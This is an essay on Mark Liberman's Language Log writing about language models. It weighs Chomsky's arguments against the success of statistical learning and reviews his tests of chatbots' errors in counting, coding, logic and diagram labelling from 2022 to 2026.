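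A story Liberman told three years later, in Language Log's *Philosophical arguments about methodology*, suggests why he might be slow to accept a proof that language models cannot work. In the summer of 1966, when he was seventeen, he heard the linguist Roman Jakobson give a talk, perhaps about the metre of Serbo-Croatian epics. Afterwards the philosopher Jerry Fodor said that Jakobson was a structuralist, and that structuralist methods amounted to a loose version of a context-free grammar, a type of rule system that Chomsky had shown to be inadequate for human language. Fodor asked why Jakobson was still going around giving talks. Jakobson suggested that this inadequacy might not matter much for epic metre. He then said that he very much liked the ideas of a young man at MIT named Fodor, and asked whether the questioner knew him.

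Liberman drew no moral from this, but Fodor's reasoning closely resembles an argument that Futrell and Mahowald call the "String Statistics Strawman":

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that statistics about strings cannot capture such a system.
4. So language models do not capture language.

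The third step is flawed because Chomsky's demonstration concerned models that count short sequences of words. A system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as a child who learns from sounds ends up knowing more than sounds. Fodor had similarly used a result about one kind of grammar to dismiss everything Jakobson did.

### Rationalism, evolution and merge

People usually call Chomsky a nativist, meaning that he thinks important parts of our knowledge of language are inborn. Liberman, a former student of his, wrote on Language Log in February 2022 that Chomsky's "fundamental allegiance is to rationalism". As Liberman understands him, Chomsky thinks that people don't need to learn the central features of language because those features follow from "the logic of the situation", perhaps after one small initial mutation.

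The distinction matters because evolution could build knowledge of language into the genome. Suppose that people who were slightly better at handling nested phrases had more surviving children. Over many generations, the human genome would come to reflect facts about language, and babies would be born with a head start in learning it. Liberman calls this "a kind of empiricism", in which learning takes place in the genome instead of the brain. By this reasoning, an ordinary nativist who believes in natural selection is indirectly an empiricist. Chomsky rejects both this kind of empiricism and the kind in which the brain does the learning.

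At the first Chomsky lecture Liberman attended, in the autumn of 1965, Chomsky said that the only adequate theory of human learning so far was Plato's, that we remember things from previous lives. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that this could not be a serious scientific hypothesis, and Chomsky replied that it was better than anything psychologists had come up with since. Liberman retold the exchange in a comment on his Language Log post about bees. He thought that Chomsky liked to shock people and did not believe in reincarnation.

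The 2023 essay only partly fits Liberman's description of Chomsky. Its reference to a "genetically installed" operating system sounds like plain nativism, but the "almost mathematical elegance" it sees in human languages sounds closer to that description.

The small mutation would have given us merge, an operation that takes two items and makes a unit of them:

Merge(old, books) = {old, books}

Merge(read, {old, books}) = {read, {old, books}}

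The output of one step can be the input of the next, so a single operation can build sentences of any length. Linguists call this reuse recursion. Liberman paraphrases Chomsky's definition of it as "the ability to create complex structures via hierarchical combination of simpler ones". The braces show which words belong together but not their order. No word is third at this level, which is one reason Chomsky expects no human language to have a rule about the third word.

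David Marjanović, a reader of the 2022 post, linked to a new paper in which a program learned a range of grammars from strings of symbols alone. He thought the paper demolished the "poverty of the stimulus", the argument that children know more about their language than the speech they hear could teach them. Liberman saw the paper as part of a wider "migration back towards empiricism", driven largely by deep learning, but he also thought it "entirely consistent" with Chomsky's recent position. If merge is the only thing special to human language, a program could learn everything else from data without contradicting Chomsky.

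Marjanović answered that any three-word sentence already contains two merges, so the paper could hardly have contradicted the theory, and he doubted that anything could. That seems a fair criticism of Liberman's attempt at reconciliation. Another reader, DJL, denied that there was any conflict to reconcile, because the grammars in the paper belonged to artificial languages. Language models are a harder case for both sides. They learn from ordinary human text, nobody builds merge into them, and Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments in which researchers intervened inside models and found hierarchical structure there. People may still be born with merge, but evidently a learner can acquire nested structure without starting from it. The 2023 essay also credits the child with an elaborate system of "principles and parameters", which gives an empiricist more to dispute than merge alone.

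### How much text a child needs

The best argument for Chomsky's side is that language models learn from far more data than children do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 36 million by the age of five. Ten trillion words, a plausible amount of training data for a recent large model, is more than 250,000 times as many. Liberman had already conceded the point in his Language Log post about Bing. He noted there that many people think machines could learn from as little data as children do, given the right nativist or rationalist assumptions, or perhaps other senses and a more active part in their own learning, without saying which of these he favored.

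Liberman's view that quantity had nonetheless turned into quality is a reasonable answer to Chomsky's 1957 argument that the method could not work at all, because a method can work even if it needs a lot of text. The 2023 essay repeats Chomsky's argument when it denies that anyone could learn the correct explanations of language "just by marinating in big data". Liberman's view doesn't answer the separate claim about how children learn, because a machine trained on most of the internet doesn't settle that question.

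Small experiments come closer to settling it. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who had met only simple sentences like "The dog is hungry" could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is", and would then say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Linguists have long cited children's preference for the structural rule as evidence that something inborn guides them. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which neural networks trained on this task learned the rule based on word order. In 2025 other researchers used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the structural rule. So the data need not rule out the word-order rule, but something about the learner still has to favour the structural one.

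Researchers can now train small models from scratch on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity to train one costs about 36 cents. They point out that word counts alone can mislead, because a child gets fewer words than a model but a much richer experience with them. If small models keep failing to learn structures that every five-year-old has mastered, that will be better evidence for an inborn contribution to language, as Chomsky claims, than the size of ChatGPT's training set.

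### Where this puts him

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi drew the most radical conclusion in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). Futrell and Mahowald summarise this view as holding that traditional ideas about linguistic structure proved useless or worse for building machines that talk, so linguists should start again from neural networks. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied later that year. They stressed how little speech children need to learn a language, compared learning about the mind from language models to learning about bird flight from aeroplanes, and argued that a scientific theory has to explain as well as predict.

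Liberman shares Piantadosi's view that an approach Chomsky's followers had dismissed has succeeded, and he accepts what Kodner and his colleagues emphasise about children and about explanation. But he does not want to start linguistics again. In a reply under the 2022 Language Log post, he said he did not endorse "denying or minimizing Noam's contributions", though he also blamed Chomsky for over-politicising the field.

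Liberman's view is closest to that of Futrell and Mahowald, who hold that language models don't replace linguistic theories but do force linguists to rethink some of them. They write that a connectionist or a student of word distributions from the 1980s could fairly say of today's models, "see, I knew it could work!", but that a follower of Chomsky could not easily do so. Liberman had said much the same on behalf of Harris. Futrell and Mahowald draw on a large body of experiments, while Liberman offered "my own impression" in an update to a blog post.

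Futrell and Mahowald's middle position has not convinced everyone on Chomsky's side. Heinz and Jon Rawski called it an illusion. Futrell and Mahowald had framed their argument as a friendly lunch between Norm, a formal linguist, and Claudette, who builds talking machines. Heinz and Rawski replied that "Norm is on the menu". They might object in the same way to Liberman's offer to let Chomsky keep merge while the machines learn the rest.

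## What did he conclude from models' errors, and how has that held up?

Since 2022 Liberman has regularly tested language models in public, usually by asking one a few questions and posting the answers. In 2023 he agreed that they could not reason, which was a fair judgment of the models he tried but describes the models of 2026 poorly. His complaints about counting and labelling have held up better.

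### Ducks, lions and roosters

The first of these tests came out of a talk about generic statements. In *Generic Plurals Considered Harmful*, Liberman (2022) pointed out that people accept "ducks lay eggs" although at most half of ducks do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only 14% did in one study, yet reject "books are paperbacks", which is true of most books. He drew on the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who argues that such judgments depend partly on whether a property is characteristic of the kind, or dangerous. The text a program learns from will therefore include "ducks lay eggs" many times, but little evidence that only the females do. Liberman thought this was a particular problem for AI researchers who hoped to turn large text collections into an understanding of the world.

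He illustrated it with two conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3, which he also posted on Language Log in *Conversations with GPT-3* (2022). In the shorter one, GPT-3 said that all ducks lay eggs. When asked about lions, and then whether lions have manes, it said both times that it wasn't sure about lions.

The longer conversation went better for a while. GPT-3 correctly answered that roosters don't lay eggs, that lions don't either because they are mammals, and that only female lions give birth. But it also answered that male ducks lay eggs, and repeated this when Liberman drew attention to the contrast with male lions. Its answers about roosters did not fit together either. It called roosters and chickens two different types of poultry, and two questions later gave "roosters" as the word for male chickens:

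1. Every male chicken is a rooster.
2. No rooster is a chicken.
3. So there are no male chickens.

Liberman called all this "an interesting combination of success and failure". In the talk he had ranked three tasks by difficulty. The easy one was answering a question about ducks and then follow-up questions. A harder one was identifying the research a newspaper column cited and saying whether the column described it accurately. The hardest was summarizing and evaluating the social-science literature on a disputed question, and he said a system that could do that "would really be 'artificial intelligence'". GPT-3 still had room to improve on the easy task.

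In December 2022 Liberman asked ChatGPT four questions and reported that it did "much better than GPT-3 in the cases where I've checked". ChatGPT specified that female ducks lay the eggs and that lionesses bear live young. It also said that ticks can carry Lyme disease but not all do. Liberman did not ask again about male ducks or roosters.

One wrong answer shows that a model can make mistakes, but a few right answers are weak evidence about how often it does. If a model got 30% of such questions wrong, independently of one another, it would still get four in a row right about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time.

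How the examples were chosen also matters. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who was testing GPT-3 in the same weeks as Liberman, described his published examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentioned that he had left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 got one story right. Liberman did not say how many conversations he had tried. His samples are good for showing what kind of mistake a model makes, and he rarely claimed they showed more.

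### A forecast about Alexa

The December post was mainly about why voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa were still so limited when ChatGPT was so fluent. Language Log quoted five reasons from Gary Marcus, including the one about words and actions that had surprised Philip Taylor. Marcus also thought that the models made too many errors, that nobody could stop them from insulting people or inventing things, and that Amazon didn't want to be sued. The fifth reason was that a talkative Alexa would raise hopes that it could wash the dishes. Marcus concluded that a product reliable enough for millions of homes was "still a long, long way away".

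Liberman called this explanation "sensible (and plausible)", endorsing the reasons but quoting the forecast without comment. A reader called astrange thought the main obstacle was money, since the models were expensive to run and the assistants were free.

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on large language models, in February 2025 and began offering it to customers that spring. That was a little over two years after Marcus wrote, sooner than most people would take "a long, long way" to mean. The risk of errors and lawsuits that worried him may well explain why it took even that long.

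### Bard edits the Declaration of Independence

By the summer of 2023, articles were saying that people no longer needed to learn to program. This puzzled Liberman, who had found that models failed at very simple programming tasks. In the Language Log post *LLMs as coders?*, he gave Google's chatbot Bard the 71-word first sentence of the Declaration of Independence and asked for some edits.

Bard capitalized every word when asked to capitalize every other word. When asked for the sentence backwards, it shuffled the words, beginning with the 71st, 69th, 70th and 67th. It could list the even numbers up to 25 and print the sentence as a numbered list. But when Liberman asked it to leave out the even-numbered words, it kept 26 words, almost all of them wrong, and gave the count as 36. Another reader, Brett, noticed that a correct answer would have had 36 words.

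A reader called Joe objected that programmers don't do such jobs by hand, and that Bard might do better if Liberman asked it for a program. Liberman had tried that too, and Bard's scripts usually ran but did something other than what he asked for. He then asked Bard and Microsoft's Bing for some slightly more useful programs in three languages, and every program crashed or stopped with an error. He concluded that in practice models "generally fail badly at designing and implementing (even simple) algorithms".

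Joe had also described the models as "fancy Autocomplete". Liberman answered "Of course", but he wanted to know why Bard would count backwards in such a strange order, and added, "This is not the action of a mere stochastic parrot." He may have been half joking. His argument against calling the model a parrot is unusual because it relies on the model making a mistake that no text would have taught it.

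### "LLMs can't reason?"

Two months later Liberman found a more systematic case. Konstantine Arkoudas had given GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 21 varied reasoning problems and analysed its answers in detail. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas credited it with "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance" but judged it "utterly incapable of reasoning". It contradicted itself, misapplied elementary techniques and did not grasp basic concepts such as the material conditional.

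The material conditional is the logician's version of "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a farm has the rule "If a duck is male, it wears a ring", and an inspector has four record cards, each showing one fact about a different duck: male, female, ringed, unringed. To find any violations, the inspector must check the male duck, which may have no ring, and the unringed duck, which may be male. The female duck and the ringed duck can't break the rule. Many people get puzzles of this form wrong, which is a reason not to conclude too much from any single wrong answer by a machine.

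Language Log's *LLMs can't reason?* highlighted a passage of Arkoudas's conclusion as especially important. Arkoudas argues there that a search engine can in principle catch a model's invented facts about the world, but logic has to hold in every possible world, and a brand new problem leaves nothing to look up. The model could pass the problem to a separate reasoning program, but it would have to choose a suitable program, judge whether one call would be enough, and translate the problem into the program's notation and the result back. Hard problems also have to be broken into parts, and planning that already takes reasoning.

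Liberman wrote that Arkoudas's findings agreed with his own "much more limited" experiments, and with the obvious idea that developers train language models for a different job. He was surprised by how well the models pretended to answer questions that were beyond them. He first compared this to behaviour any teacher or student would recognise, then called that comparison "far too parochial" and said anyone with experience of people would recognise it. A biology teacher called Wanda wrote that the free version of ChatGPT was about as good at hard problems as her B students, who she suspected were also doing word association.

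Liberman ended by saying that reasoning deserved active investigation instead of "a naive confidence that it's already been solved, or soon will be solved". One of his readers, Mehmet Oguz Derin, was more optimistic. He thought that the models could reason, but only to a limited depth, and that researchers were already getting better results by letting them work through intermediate steps.

Four days later, in Language Log's *More on LLMs' current problem-solving abilities* (2023), Liberman reported on SciBench, a test by Xiaoxuan Wang and colleagues. Earlier tests had mostly used school-level, multiple-choice questions, but SciBench took problems from university textbooks in mathematics, chemistry and physics, and from undergraduate exams in computer science and mathematics. The researchers tested two models with various styles of prompt, and the overall score was 35.80%. No style was clearly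 the best, and some improved one skill but weakened another.

Liberman said this was more or less what he would have expected. Overall, he considered the models "very valuable tools, whose full value has yet to be demonstrated", but very far from "general intelligence".

His readers disagreed about what a score of a third of the marks meant. Chester Draws thought that most people would score lower. AntC replied that a person can say "that's not my field", whereas a model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones. This is a serious practical objection, but it concerns a model's ability to signal when it may be wrong more than its ability to solve problems.

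### Letters, labels and Tom Hanks

In the summer of 2024, people were sharing screenshots of chatbots that found two r's in "strawberry". In Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), Liberman wondered whether OpenAI's secretive Strawberry project would add the ability to count. He continued his tests that December by asking GPT-4o how many e's there are in his usual sentence from the Declaration. According to Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, the model went through the sentence word by word, left out some words, miscounted others and gave a total of 56. Its own figures added up to 55, and the right answer was 50. When he asked again, it wrote a short program and got 50.

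The usual explanation is tokenization. A reader, Chris Button, reported that OpenAI's software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model doesn't receive the individual letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly. Liberman replied that this didn't explain why the developers had not steered the model towards a method it could evidently use. He concluded that such systems were useful but "not generally reliable outside of cases they've been specifically trained and tested on". In the medium term, he expected many systems tailored to particular problems to prevail, rather than a single system that solves everything.

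Almost eight weeks later, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) described a test in which models had to write a paragraph where the second letter of each sentence spelled out "CODE". Several models used the first letters instead. o1 pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, got it right after four minutes and ten seconds. Liberman still advised readers to be careful about trusting any current system with a task that involves counting.

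In 2025 Liberman also placed himself "generally among those who see current LLMs as 'stochastic parrots'", which he had not done in his two posts about the parrots paper. He wrote this at the start of *Self-aware LLMs?*, which the link list *AI links June 2025* (2025) quotes, and immediately added that there were lots of anecdotes pointing the other way. His description of himself fits poorly with what he had said about Bard, and even less well with his praise of Zellig Harris.

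GPT-5 came out that August and gave him evidence in both directions. In Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* he asked it for a labeled map of the United States, and it labeled North Dakota "MOROTA" and Florida "FEORDA". But when he asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, the list was perfect. As the reader Gregory Kusnick suggested, GPT-5 had probably drawn the names on the map as shapes that look like writing, rather than as words.

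In September, in Language Log's *GPT-5 can parse headlines!*, he tested "They cancelled the ceremony to honor Tom Hanks". Either the ceremony was meant to honor Hanks, or cancelling it was. GPT-5 drew a correct tree for each reading and chose the first as more natural. Liberman had also discovered its "surprising ability" to put ambiguities of scope into correct predicate logic. "Every visitor fed a duck", to invent an example, can mean that each visitor fed some duck or other, or that one duck got fed by everyone:

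∀x (Visitor(x) → ∃y (Duck(y) ∧ Fed(x, y)))

∃y (Duck(y) ∧ ∀x (Visitor(x) → Fed(x, y)))

The arrow is the material conditional, which Arkoudas had listed among the concepts GPT-4 lacked. Liberman asked whether GPT-5 passes such sentences to special subsystems, and whether it uses such analyses when it learns and answers questions. If it does, he wrote, "that's quite different from just predicting the next token". He doubted that it analyzed much of its training text this way, since one sentence had taken it 25 seconds. In 2022 he had told Taylor flatly that no explicit semantic model was involved, but now he was treating a related question as open.

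Eight days later, in Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), he called GPT-5 "impressively good at some things" and "shockingly bad at others". It drew a good cat but put the labels for the cat's body parts in absurd places. He expected it to do no better with a picture he supplied, but after trying one he reported that he had been wrong.

His posts from 2026 make similar criticisms. Liberman (2026), in *AI Spontaneities?*, wrote that AI still could not "talk like a human being" the way the investor Marc Andreessen does on a podcast. In August, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) began, "The singularity may have arrived, but AI systems still can't label diagrams", though it granted that AI systems produce impressive texts and pictures.

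### What the newer models can do

Of Liberman's conclusions, the one about programming has held up worst. In 2023, Bard could not reliably extract the text between two tags. In 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate his program Bun from one programming language to another, which would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. According to an account quoted in Willison (2026), the project checked the translation with a test suite of a million assertions and with reviews intended to find faults. Anthropic's coding tool had been running on the new version for nearly a month by then, and "barely anyone noticed".

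Researchers were still arguing about reasoning in June 2025, when a group at Apple reported that models trained to reason suffered "a complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles became complex enough. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the puzzles resembled the many other trick questions that expose failings in language models.

The next month OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. SciBench and Olympiad scores aren't directly comparable, but in two years models had gone from failing most textbook problems to solving most Olympiad problems. The Olympiad's problems are new each year, so the models could not have memorised the solutions.

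A year earlier Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which couples a language model with a system that learns by trial and error, had solved three of the 2024 problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a step Arkoudas had called far from straightforward. But AlphaProof found the proofs itself, which is very nearly the case Arkoudas described, a new problem with nothing to look up. The computer check also limits Liberman's comparison with people who bluff, because a bluffed proof would fail it.

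Liberman was right in 2023 that nobody had solved reasoning, but he was too cautious when he warned against being confident that somebody soon would, at least for mathematics. He expected many tailored systems. AlphaProof fits that expectation, but GPT-5 and Claude are general-purpose models, although they often call on specialized tools, as he would have wanted GPT-4o to do. The hardest task on his 2022 scale was to summarize and evaluate a disputed literature, which a mathematics contest does not test.

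Models' counting has improved less than their mathematics would suggest. The Argument, an online magazine, reports that models able to solve historic mathematical problems still miscount the n's in the days of the week. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan ask models to count longer and longer runs of repeated symbols until they fail. They want to find out whether good scores on other tasks come from general logical competence, from repeating learned procedures, or from pattern matching that only looks like following a rule.

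### Whether reasoning settles it

Reasoning is only one of the abilities that people call understanding, and formal proof is a special case of reasoning. Lean checks whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, regardless of what the terms refer to. A model's success in Lean is strong evidence that it can reason, but no evidence that it knows what a tickle feels like or means anything by its words.

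Liberman mostly drew narrow conclusions from models' errors, about what the models could do and whether people should rely on them. The errors did not prove that models lack understanding. Misspelling Florida on a map did not show that GPT-5 didn't know the name, and miscounting the letters in "strawberry" does not rule out knowing a good deal about strawberries.

Some of his readers went further. In comments on the GPT-3 post, Rick Rubenstein wrote that the model knew nothing about eggs or chickens, only which strings of words tend to follow others. A reader called /df asked why knowing how words relate to one another should not count as knowing something about the things they stand for. Both had seen the same mistakes about ducks, and they would have disagreed even if the model had made none.
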